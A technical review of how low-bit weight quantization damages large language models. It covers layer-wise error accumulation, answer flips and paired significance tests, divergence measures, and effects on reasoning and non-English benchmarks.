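In the 2-bit model, individual components behaved very differently from the originals. The feed-forward part of a Llama layer contains gates, numbers whose sign largely determines whether a neuron passes on its signal. With 2-bit GPTQ, more than 30% of the gates had the wrong sign, and the most active neurons barely overlapped with those of the original model. The cosine similarity between the quantized and original feed-forward outputs (a measure of shared direction, with a maximum of 1) was about 0.8 at 4 bits but near zero at 2 bits. Attention in the 2-bit model also spread over many tokens instead of concentrating on a few.

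Zhou and colleagues then quantized progressively more layers of Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the first, and left the rest at 16 bits. The table shows how many answers the model retained.

| Layers at 2 bits | Prompts the 4-bit model answered correctly | Prompts the 4-bit model failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First | 65.47% | 15.03% |
| First two | 41.65% | 5.29% |
| First three | 24.66% | 2.50% |
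| First four | 10.72% | 1.04% |
| First six | 2.51% | 0.38% |

Quantizing the first two layers to 2 bits caused damage that the thirty remaining full-precision layers could not undo. Two in five answers survived, and each further 2-bit layer removed a large part of those that remained. The damage seems to accumulate rapidly across layers, although the paper describes it as instantaneous and irreversible.

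Protecting sensitive weights did not restore the 2-bit model, and neither did EoRA, a method that adds small correction matrices. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a collapsed model needs to be reconstructed, for example by fine-tuning.

A weaker piece of their evidence is that, at 2 bits, the error in the activations pointed largely along the main directions of the original signal (an alignment of about 0.8, against 0.3 at 4 bits). They take this as a sign that the error is not random noise, but it partly follows from the collapse itself. The error equals the quantized activation minus the original, so if the quantized model has lost the signal, the error contains that signal with its sign reversed.

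The same model also took two broader tests, with five solved examples in each prompt. Retention is in brackets.

| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.42 | 61.44 (95%) | 49.11 (63%) | 24.18 (−2%) |
| GSM8K | 56.79 | 51.33 (90%) | 10.16 (18%) | 0.99 (2%) |

The 3-bit model resembled the 4-bit one internally, with its main directions of activation partly preserved, yet it lost more than four-fifths of its GSM8K score. This complicates the division into two failures, because a weakened signal can evidently be enough to ruin a task that requires many correct steps in a row.

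### Whether 2 bits must cause a collapse

All the 2-bit evidence in this study comes from GPTQ and AWQ, which were already known to fail at that width. QTIP kept 91% of the above-chance commonsense accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 2 bits, which would be impossible if the model's layers had stopped working. Zhou and colleagues partly accept that 2-bit models need not fail this way, writing that the failures are "not strictly tied to specific bit-widths". They did not run their internal tests on a codebook model, so how well such a model recalls facts and how its layers behave are still unknown.

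Error differs greatly between methods at the same bit width. On Gaussian weights at 2 bits, QTIP's squared error is 0.07 times the variance, compared with 0.25 times for an even grid with groups of 128. QTIP's 2-bit error is much closer to the even grid's error at 3 bits, which is about 0.05 times the variance.

The damage depends on the kind of error as well as its size, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) found for 4-bit activations in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They rounded the residual stream at a single layer, then replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size. The noise did far less harm than the rounding error to the model's ability to copy or look up items from earlier in the prompt. Rounding had set many small activations to zero, deleting part of the signal in a coordinated way. After a full rotation, the rounding error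 behaved much more like noise. These tests did not involve 2-bit weights.

Reconstruction may also be less necessary than Zhou and colleagues suggest, since training only the scales in *EfficientQAT* recovered much of a 2-bit model's accuracy without changing its codes. Part of the problem may be that GPTQ and AWQ optimise each layer separately. *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs* reports that, with the same data, minimising layer-by-layer error nearly always did worse than training on the whole model's loss, especially at very low precision.

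*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how the reasoning of two Qwen3 models breaks down at 2 bits. These results should be read with similar caution, because the paper also relies on GPTQ and notes that QuIP# might partly ease the failures.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

A follow-up by the same team, *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), treats the damage as a matter of degree. It measures the ratio of signal to noise in each layer's output, in decibels, and splits it into three parts:

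SNR = M + S − N

M compares the size of the original weights with the size of their rounding errors. S measures how strongly the original weights respond to a task's activations, and N measures how strongly the rounding errors respond to them. Suppose an output has two weights of 1, with rounding errors of 0.1 and −0.1. Inputs of 3 and 2 give an output of 5 and an error of 0.1, or 2%. Inputs of 3 and −2 give an output of 1 and an error of 0.5, or 50%. The same rounded weights can therefore work well for one task and badly for another.

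As GPTQ reduced the weights from 8 bits to 2, M fell steadily and N hardly changed. At 3 bits, the ratio was lower on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, mainly because GSM8K's activations amplified the errors more. In 98.3% of 177 comparisons that varied only the bit width, the model with the higher ratio also retained more accuracy.

Errors also grow or shrink as they pass through later layers. If R is the accumulated error relative to the signal, Q the error that one layer adds and G the factor by which that layer amplifies what it receives, then

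R_next ≈ G × R + Q

If each of 32 layers adds an error of 0.01, the final error is 0.10 when G is 0.9, 0.32 when G is 1, and 2.0 when G is 1.1. Amplifying the error by 10% in every layer is therefore enough to make it larger than the signal.

In Qwen3 models quantized to 3 bits, error inherited from earlier layers outweighed newly added error at every depth. The smaller models amplified the inherited error through their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or reduced it. This helps explain why larger models tolerate 3 bits better. With GPTQ, overall retention at 3 bits rose from 31% for the 0.6B model to 88% for the 14B model, but at 2 bits no size retained more than 8.4%. Amplification was measured only at 3 bits, so these results do not explain the drop from 3 bits to 2.

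### Why some texts suffer more than others

In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much quantization raised the loss on each of 10,000 web texts. They tested several methods at 3 and 4 bits on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The loss increases had an average correlation of 0.82 between methods, so different methods mostly damaged the same texts. The original model therefore largely determines which texts quantization damages most.

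The badly affected texts had unusually small activations in the residual stream, with fewer outliers. This is surprising, since large activations multiply the errors in weights. Normalization explains it. Before each activation vector enters the feed-forward part, normalization rescales it and multiplies every entry by a learned weight, which is often very small for the largest outliers.

For example, suppose the learned weights are 0.1 for the first entry and 1 for the others. Dividing the vectors (10, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1) by their respective root-mean-squares and multiplying by these weights gives about (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76). The second vector started out shorter but ends up more than three times as long as the first, so it amplifies errors in the next weights more.

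Chang and colleagues also used patching to locate the damage. On the most affected tenth of the texts, Llama3-8B had a perplexity of 5.62 at 16 bits and 10.68 with 3-bit AWQ. Copying gate outputs from the full-precision model into the upper half of the layers lowered perplexity to 6.42, while copying attention outputs lowered it only to 9.27. In a similar test with another 3-bit format, copying the gates' inputs worked almost as well as copying their outputs, but restoring the gates' weights to 16 bits hardly helped. The main problem was therefore noise that had built up before the gates.

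The two studies of activations and inputs measured different things, which is why their findings on rare knowledge seem to disagree. Chang and colleagues found that questions about the least popular subjects lost little accuracy, but a model that knows few rare facts has little accuracy to lose on them. Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted only questions that the original model had answered correctly, and found that 4-bit activations mostly removed rare facts. Facts that none of the other three models knew disappeared six to eight times as often as facts that all of them knew.

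### Neurons at 4 and 8 bits

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, looked at individual neurons and found no drastic change at 4 or 8 bits. "Dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input, made up 23.4% of the first layer of OPT-6.7B at both 4 and 16 bits. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to predictions rose from 966 at 16 bits to 1,104 at 4 bits in Phi-2, but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. Accuracy on tests that included PIQA and HellaSwag mostly fell by 1% to 4%. The study did not cover 2 or 3 bits, where these counts might show a collapse.

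Quantization can change a model's activations without damaging the model. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model almost perfectly from the activations after the first quantized layer, while the same comparison based on generated text did no better than chance. Even the 8-bit version was easy to distinguish from its activations, although 8-bit rounding usually causes no measurable loss of accuracy.

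### Where extra bits help most

If a few layers cause most of the damage, storing only those layers at higher precision would repair much of it with little extra memory. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested this on nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and 22 tasks, including the usual five. They rounded every layer to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, using one scale per row. They then raised each layer to 8 bits in turn and measured how much this closed the gap between 4-bit and 8-bit accuracy.

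Three cheaper ways of finding the important layers failed:

- Changes in the attention heads that a task uses did not predict its loss. A correlation of 0.38 fell to 0.05 after accounting for the model and the type of task.
- The layers that patching identified as most important to the prediction, the first and last, recovered at most 13% of the gap in six of the nine models.
- Statistics of the weights identified the best layer only in Llama models.

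The damage was mostly spread across layers. Even when Hu and Ramachandran restored the most helpful layers first, they had to restore an average of 20% of the layers to recover half the gap and 49% to recover three-quarters. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where restoring three early layers recovered essentially the whole gap.

They also compared two ways of using an extra 0.146 bits per weight. One gave every group of 128 weights its own scale, and the other raised the most helpful layers to 8 bits. The table shows the share of the gap each recovered.

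| Model | Smaller groups everywhere | Best layers at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 73% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63% | 37% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 15% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33% | 5% |

Smaller groups did better on all eight models that could use them, even though the layer-by-layer option had the advantage of choosing layers by their scores on the test itself. However, in a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-8B, the budget allowed only about 1.3 layers at 8 bits, so it could not cover the three layers that mattered. Hu and Ramachandran did not test whether the pattern holds in models that already use GPTQ or groups of 128.

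### Local or spread-out damage

Zhou et al. and Hu and Ramachandran both tested three of the same or closely related models at 4 bits, but their results agree for only one.

| Model | Zhou and colleagues | Hu and Ramachandran |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 or 3.1, 8B | first few layers | second layer most important (44% of the gap) |
| Mistral-7B | first few layers | last layer most important (51%) |
| Qwen3-8B | spread evenly | three early layers (about 100%) |

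The conflict could come from the methods, since one team used GPTQ in groups of 128 and tested factual recall, while the other used plain rounding by row and averaged many tasks. The Qwen3-8B result is also somewhat doubtful, because in Hu and Ramachandran's tests the full-precision model scored below the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B and well below its own 4-bit GPTQ version.

Results from Chang and colleagues support the view that damage is spread out. When they kept the last 7 of Mistral-12B's 40 layers at 16 bits, perplexity on the worst-affected texts fell only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the original model. Restoring 18% of the layers therefore removed about 17% of the added loss, roughly as expected if the damage were evenly spread. Sathyanarayanan and Xu traced the retrieval damage from 4-bit activations to a few dozen attention heads, but no single head accounted for it,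 and keeping those heads at 8 bits did not repair the model.

The disagreement may come partly from the size of the errors. According to *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, when weight errors are small, the increase in perplexity is the sum of each layer's contribution. Hu and Ramachandran's results at 4 bits mostly fit this rule. In five models, restoring two layers together recovered 0.91 to 1.10 times the sum of the gains from restoring each layer alone. Jokar points out that the rule can fail at very low bit widths, where the errors are no longer small.

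*From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) reports a test on Mistral in which a program that assumed additive damage assigned 2 bits to six of the seven weight matrices in the first layer and more bits elsewhere, for an average of 4.3 bits. The resulting model used more bits than one with uniform precision but had worse perplexity. The test used a single run and a small sample of text, but its result agrees with the progressive 2-bit experiment on Llama. One early layer at 2 bits can do severe damage on its own, whereas a 4-bit model's losses can be spread over many layers.

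## Answer-by-answer checks: what average accuracy hides

Two models can have the same accuracy and still answer many questions differently. Comparing a quantized model with its original item by item reveals these differences. It also makes small losses easier to tell from chance, because both models answer the same questions. In tests from 2024, 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ turned right answers wrong or wrong answers right on roughly 2% to 9% of items in the usual five benchmarks, while accuracy barely changed.

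### Which differences exceed chance

A benchmark is a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model would get a share p of that larger set right, each answer behaves like a coin toss that comes up right with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p), and averaging N independent tosses divides the variance by N. The standard error of the measured accuracy is therefore

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

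In tests by Huang and colleagues, the 16-bit LLaMA3-8B scored 50.4% on ARC-Challenge (1,172 questions) and 60.2% on HellaSwag (10,042 questions). The standard errors are 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points.

If two models answered separate random samples, their variances would add. The standard error of the difference would then be 2.1 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.7 on HellaSwag and 0.7 on the five-task average. Researchers usually treat a difference as real when it exceeds about two standard errors, which here means 4.0, 1.4 and 1.3 points. These are the 4-bit scores for LLaMA3-8B:

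| Method | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Five-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 50.4 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| RTN | 45.0 | 56.8 | 63.9 |
| GPTQ | 47.7 | 59.0 | 67.3 |
| AWQ | 49.3 | 59.1 | 68.2 |
| SliM-LLM | 49.4 | 58.7 | 67.9 |
| QuIP | 47.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 |

By this standard, the last four methods are indistinguishable. Only round-to-nearest is clearly worse, and even its 2.7-point gap to GPTQ on ARC-Challenge would be inconclusive on its own. The 1.2-point spread among AQLM, QuIP# and QTIP on 2-bit Llama-2-7B is also inconclusive, since the standard error is about 0.8. But AWQ's 2.7-point lead over GPTQ on 3-bit LLaMA3-8B is about four standard errors.

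### Flips and paired tests

This calculation overstates the noise, because researchers test both models on the same questions. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 two-option questions right, and compare two possible quantized versions:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 650 | 635 |
| Right before, wrong after | 50 | 65 |
| Wrong before, right after | 50 | 35 |
| Wrong before and after | 250 | 265 |
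| Accuracy after quantization | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| Flips | 10% | 10% |

A flip is an item whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Version A has the same accuracy as the original, but a tenth of its answers differ.

Version B lost 3 points and has almost certainly become worse. The 900 items without a flip contribute nothing to the difference, so the test uses only the 100 flips. If quantization did no net harm, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of at least the 65 harmful flips observed would be only 0.18%. If the two versions had been tested on separate samples, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the loss could easily be chance.

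This is a one-sided form of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend it for compressed models. If there is no real loss and a share f of the items flips, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(f / N)

With 50% accuracy and 10% flips, the unpaired formula gives a standard error about 2.2 times too large. Kübler and colleagues applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a quantized KV cache and attention. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points over several benchmarks, but a drop that large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 trials. They also recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, since these lengthen the evaluation without helping to detect a loss.

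### Flips in 4-bit models

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts flips in Llama 2 and Yi chat models under six quantization schemes. The table shows its results for Llama-2-7B chat with 4-bit GPTQ, alongside standard errors calculated with the two formulas above.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Flips | SE, unpaired | SE, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.0 | 4.9% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
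| ARC-Easy | −1.3 | 5.6% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.4 | 8.2% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | −0.4 | 3.9% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| WinoGrande | −0.9 | 8.6% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | −0.8 | 6.2% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Dutta and colleagues call accuracy changes of up to 2 points negligible and conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to the effects of compression. Kübler and colleagues reply that the 2-point threshold is arbitrary, and the table supports them. The average loss is about one standard error without pairing but nearly three with it, so researchers can detect the loss from accuracy if they compare individual answers.

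Kübler and colleagues also note that flips occur without quantization. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of the additions, so the same model can answer differently on different hardware or in a different batch. This numerical noise probably explains few of the flips in the table, because an 8-bit GPTQ version of the same model flipped only 0.3% to 0.6% of the items. It matters more when a model writes long answers, since one changed token can alter everything after it.

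Quantization corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B chat answered 63 of every 100 questions correctly. A 4-bit version got about 3.2 of these wrong. It also changed its answer on 4.9 of the 37 questions the original had missed, and 2.4 of those new answers were correct. Wrong answers changed more readily because the original model was less confident in them. The average gap in probability between its chosen option and the runner-up was 0.43 when it was wrong and 0.76 when it was right.

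A flip may not harm the user. If the original model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, they are nearly tied, and reversing their order does little harm. Dutta and colleagues concede that flips are only a warning, and that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. The harm is clearer when an application needs the same output as the original model gave. Felicio (2026) gives cached outputs and regression tests as examples in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*.

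The evidence linking flips to worse writing is mixed. On MT-Bench, 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B chat scored 7.43 at 16 bits and 6.80 with 4-bit GPTQ. But the 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under another 4-bit scheme, which is probably grading noise. Dutta and colleagues also compared some answers themselves, and at least one of their judgments is doubtful. They marked the 16-bit model right for answering that a satellite moves to a larger orbit when it slows down, although slowing down makes an orbit smaller.

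### Measuring the change in probabilities

Flips still ignore any change that leaves the top-ranked option in place. Divergence measures compare all the probabilities. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that distillation minimises. Another is the total variation distance (TV), the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For one token, with P for the original model's probabilities and Q for the quantized model's:

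TV = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

In the earlier distillation example, where KL was 0.13, TV is 0.2, because "ice" lost 0.2 of the probability to other tokens.

Dutta and colleagues found that KL and flips ranked quantized models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Felicio studied the relation on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, counting changes in the most likely next token instead of benchmark answers. The share of changed tokens was close to TV, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. KL had no such fixed relation to the share of changed tokens. Even the ratio between that share and the square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts.

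Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in probability. Suppose one quantized model shifts 2% of the probability on every token, while another shifts 20% on only every tenth token. Their average total variation (TV) distance is the same, but the second model's average KL is about ten times as high. On mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and most of the change falls on a few, so the same average KL corresponds to fewer changed tokens than on ordinary prose.

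KL is still a good way to rank methods on one model and one text. Felicio found that when two methods' rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, KL put them in the wrong order only 0.2% of the time. Across different models and texts, the error rate was 11% for KL and 1% for TV, so KL values from different papers are hard to compare. KL also exaggerates improvements relative to the number of changed tokens. In Gemma 3 models, quantization-aware training cut KL to 29–57% of its level after PTQ, but the number of changed tokens fell only to 55–77%.

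A small divergence doesn't guarantee good answers, and equal divergences can have very different effects on accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8.

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose TV and a symmetric relative of KL as a complement to accuracy. They tested five models in llama.cpp formats. Q4_0 uses the same bit width throughout, while Q4_K keeps sensitive parts at higher precision. These are the PIQA results for three of the models:

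| Model and format | Change in accuracy | Flips | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B, Q4_K | +0.3 | 3.4% | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B, Q4_0 | −0.2 | 4.8% | 0.560 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Q4_K | −0.2 | 2.7% | 0.052 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Q4_0 | −0.1 | 4.1% | 0.215 |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_K | −1.2 | 3.3% | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_0 | −1.9 | 4.1% | 0.030 |

Within each model, Q4_K has lower TV and fewer flips, even where accuracy doesn't separate the formats. Between models, TV is a poor guide to accuracy loss. Mistral-7B had the smallest TV but lost the most accuracy, while Teuken-7B in Q4_0 lost almost none with a TV of 0.56. One likely reason is that Qamar and colleagues measured TV only on the first token after the prompt, whereas accuracy depends on the probabilities of whole answers. A large shift in probability between tokens that don't begin any of the answer options would raise TV without affecting accuracy.

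Divergence is most useful when a model gives the same answer regardless of the question. On BoolQ, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B answered "true" to every item at every precision from 16 bits down to a 2-bit format. Their accuracy stayed at 62.2% and no answers flipped, so neither measure could detect any damage from quantization.

### When the scoring rule changes the verdict

In the LLaMA3 results of Huang and colleagues, SpinQuant with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations averages 72.1%, against 68.6% for the unquantized 16-bit model. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the quantized model retained 110% of the above-chance accuracy. The individual task scores support the earlier explanation that only the SpinQuant scores are length-normalised. SpinQuant scores 17.9 points higher than the unquantized model on HellaSwag, 3.6 higher on ARC-Challenge and 3.6 lower on ARC-Easy, but nearly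 the same on WinoGrande, where length hardly matters.

Length normalisation alone can produce a gap of about that size on HellaSwag. In *Contextual Utility of Quantization Moves in Extreme Low-Bit LLMs*, Xiao and Cao (2026) scored the same low-bit Qwen3-4B at 45.2% using raw likelihoods and 59.6% after dividing by length. A fair retention figure for SpinQuant has to come from its own paper, which compares each quantized score with a 16-bit baseline from the same tests.

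Xiao and Cao also compared two question formats on HellaSwag. They started from a Qwen3-4B at about 2.5 bits per weight and prepared 26 batches of changes to its weight codes. They made one version with all 26 batches and three others with 6, 8 or 9. Different search procedures selected these smaller sets to bring the model's answers on ARC-Challenge closer to those of the original. The researchers then tested the starting model and the four modified versions in both formats, one that lists the four endings and scores the option labels, and one that scores each ending as a continuation of the text.

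| Version | Option labels | Completion, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| 6 batches | 49.5 | 59.6 |
| 8 batches | 51.2 | 59.5 |
| 9 batches | 51.6 | 59.5 |
| All 26 batches | 41.8 | 58.8 |

On HellaSwag, the version with 9 batches beat the starting model by 2.9 points (95% interval 2.1 to 3.7) when scored by option label. When scored by completion, it was 0.2 points lower, which is within the noise. The changes may mainly have repaired the model's ability to connect an answer to its label, since it also gained almost 3 points on ARC-Challenge and MMLU in the label format. The two HellaSwag tests also used different prompt templates, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

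In the completion scores, the starting model and the version with 6 batches each got 5,990 items right, but 182 items changed from wrong to right and another 182 from right to wrong. The version with all 26 batches lost 0.8 points. An unpaired comparison, with a margin of about 1.4 points, would be inconclusive, but a paired comparison gives a 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.4 points for the loss, which excludes zero.

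These results weaken the case that HellaSwag measures common sense itself, because a change to the weights can help in one format and have no effect in the other. An unsuitable format can also make a benchmark much less informative. Qamar and colleagues measured only 32.1% on MMLU for the 16-bit LLaMA-3.1-8B, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured 63.4% with five solved examples in the prompt. A model that starts so close to chance has little accuracy to lose, so a stable score after quantization is weak evidence that it kept its knowledge.

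### Hidden changes in reasoning

A right answer can rest on poor reasoning. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) had five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters write out their reasoning on 2,000 questions at 32-bit, 16-bit and NF4 precision (NF4 is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values). Another language model then sorted the 30,000 outputs into categories. The paper reports that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points, although the largest drop in its published comparison of 32-bit and NF4 scores is 2.4.

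The types of error changed much more in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Among its wrong answers, the share that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% at 32 bits to 78% with 4-bit NF4 weights. The share in which one early error spread through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. Oladri and colleagues conclude that 4-bit weights make the model less able to sustain a chain of steps.

The rise in skipped steps is the better-supported finding, because a second language model agreed with 81% of those labels but with none of the labels for spreading errors. The paper's examples also raise doubts about how the errors were sorted. One supposedly wrong answer says that a car traveling at 60 miles per hour covers 150 miles in 2.5 hours, which is correct.

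Oladri and colleagues also counted right answers with missing or unverifiable reasoning. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, these fell from 32.0% of outputs at 32 bits to 19.2% with NF4, which by itself would be an improvement. In LLaMA-3.1-8B they fell from 29.9% to 13.6%, but the 16-bit version was already at 13.8%, so 4-bit rounding cannot be the main cause. The paper reports no significant change in the other three models, but its figures for Qwen2.5-7B are inconsistent with that. They show a fall from 15.9% to 10.6% over 2,000 questions, which is about five standard errors and too large to dismiss as chance.

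## Harder tasks and released models

A low-bit model's commonsense score does not reliably predict how well it will do on tasks that require long answers. At about 2.5 bits per weight, one version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model from August 2026, kept 99% of its above-chance accuracy on the usual five commonsense tasks but lost about 14 points on both hard science questions and programming problems. A larger "4-bit" version of the same model showed no measurable loss, even on long programming tasks.

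### Why errors can build up in long answers

In a multiple-choice test scored by likelihood, the software supplies every token of each option, so the model's own mistakes never enter its input. Even if the quantized model would have chosen a different first word, it receives the option's actual first word before it predicts the second. But when a model writes its own answer, each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next, so a wrong digit early in a calculation can spoil every later line.

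Suppose an answer takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the model never corrects itself. Then the whole answer is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 1 step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 81.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 81.8% | 13.4% |
| 3% | 97.0% | 54.4% | 0.2% |

Raising the error rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers accuracy by less than a point on a single choice but by 68 points over 200 steps. The formula underestimates accuracy for most real answers, because a different token is often a harmless paraphrase and reasoning models frequently recheck their work. But the answers are very long. ISTA-DASLab's *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ*, the model card of a 3-bit version, reports that the 16-bit Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 603,000 tokens on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, or about 20,000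 per problem.

Unsloth, which publishes low-bit files of popular models, measures how quickly a quantized model's output drifts from the original's. Its smallest "1-bit" version of Qwen3.8-27B agrees with the 16-bit model on the most likely next token about 72% of the time. If tokens were independent, the two would agree on 32 in a row only about three times in 100,000. With 99% agreement per token, they would agree on all 32 about 72% of the time. Unsloth therefore has each version continue 300 prompts for 32 tokens and compares the results with the 16-bit model's text. The prompts come from programming, mathematics, long documents and languages with non-Latin scripts. This test is stricter than single-token agreement, but 32 tokens is a tiny part of a 20,000-token answer.

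### Mathematics and programming at 3 and 4 bits

The 2025 study *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models trained on answers written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The five tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, GPQA-Diamond and AIME-120, which contains AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

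With the better of GPTQ and AWQ, 4-bit weights generally cost about a point or less, but 3-bit weights cost much more. The smallest model averaged 48.7% at 16 bits. AWQ gave 47.4% at 4 bits and 32.1% at 3 bits, while GPTQ gave 46.6% and 38.1%. These are the AWQ scores by test:

| Test | 4-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-120 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 | 82.6 | 48.8 |
| GSM8K | 83.5 | 65.8 |
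| LiveCodeBench | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.3 | 37.9 |

Going from 4 bits to 3 cut the AIME-120 score by 86% but the GSM8K score by only 21%. The paper reports that, in general, harder tests had larger losses, up to four times as large as those on easier tests.

GPQA-Diamond is the only one of the five tests with answer options, and the only one on which the score did not fall. It rose by 3.5 points, which is within sampling error for 198 questions. The model writes out its reasoning on this test too, but the stable score does not show that its reasoning survived, because at 4 bits it scored only 9 points above guessing and had little accuracy to lose. The other four tests have no such floor from guessing.

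The distilled models tolerated quantization better than QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence about training methods in general, because QwQ-32B was the only model of its type. Larger quantized models offered a better balance of accuracy and speed than smaller 16-bit ones.

In this study, models that lost little accuracy wrote answers of about the usual length, but very low bit widths sometimes led to longer answers, especially in small models. The 3-bit Qwen3.8-27B on ISTA-DASLab's model card fits the first pattern. On GPQA-Diamond, it used 3.71 million tokens and scored 91.4%, while the original used 3.72 million and scored 89.9%. According to the card, each figure comes from a single run, and the 1.5-point difference in scores amounts to three questions.

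### Tests in Bangla

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests in English. Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested three models on Bangla versions of MMLU, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and BoolQ. All five are multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests, scored zero-shot by likelihood. Random guessing would average 34% across them. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores.

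| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.6 | 56.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.5 | 33.9 |

Qwen and Llama lost almost no accuracy. The largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama on the Bangla MMLU, although the paper states that Llama lost less than 1% on every test. The Bangla MMLU has 729 questions, so the drop is about one standard error.

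Hossain and colleagues conclude that the model family and the quantization format matter more than the bit width, because accuracy fell to the level of guessing with the 8-bit version of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A faulty or mismatched file is a more likely cause, since 8-bit rounding rarely reduces accuracy noticeably. The 8-bit file's name also includes "ShiningValiant3", which suggests that it holds a modified version of the model rather than the baseline model.

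The paper's finding that reading comprehension is more robust than reasoning has a similar weakness. It is based mainly on gpt-oss-20b losing only 3 points on BoolQ. But the 16-bit model scored 53.9% on that test, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it could hardly have lost more.

The study cannot show whether quantization hurts accuracy more in Bangla than in English, because 8-bit weights are a mild test and it has no English scores for the same files. Prejzner's Polish experiment, in which a 2-bit model kept about 93% of its 16-bit score, is more informative about low bit widths.

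### Commonsense and reasoning scores for the same files

The model card *Qwen3.8 27B GSQ RCO GGUF* provides the most direct evidence on whether commonsense scores predict reasoning. ISTA-DASLab, a research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, quantized Qwen3.8-27B with two of its own methods. GSQ learns the grid value for each weight together with the scales, and RCO chooses a format for each weight matrix so that the whole file meets a size limit. The card compares the resulting files with Unsloth's, which also vary the precision between layers.

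| Version | Bits per weight | Five-task average | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 74.3 | 100.0 | 89.9 | 85.7 |
| Unsloth | 3.52 | 75.5 | 96.7 | 89.9 | 84.0 |
| GSQ and RCO | 3.50 | 74.5 | 100.0 | 89.4 | 85.7 |
| GSQ and RCO | 3.00 | 74.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 84.6 |
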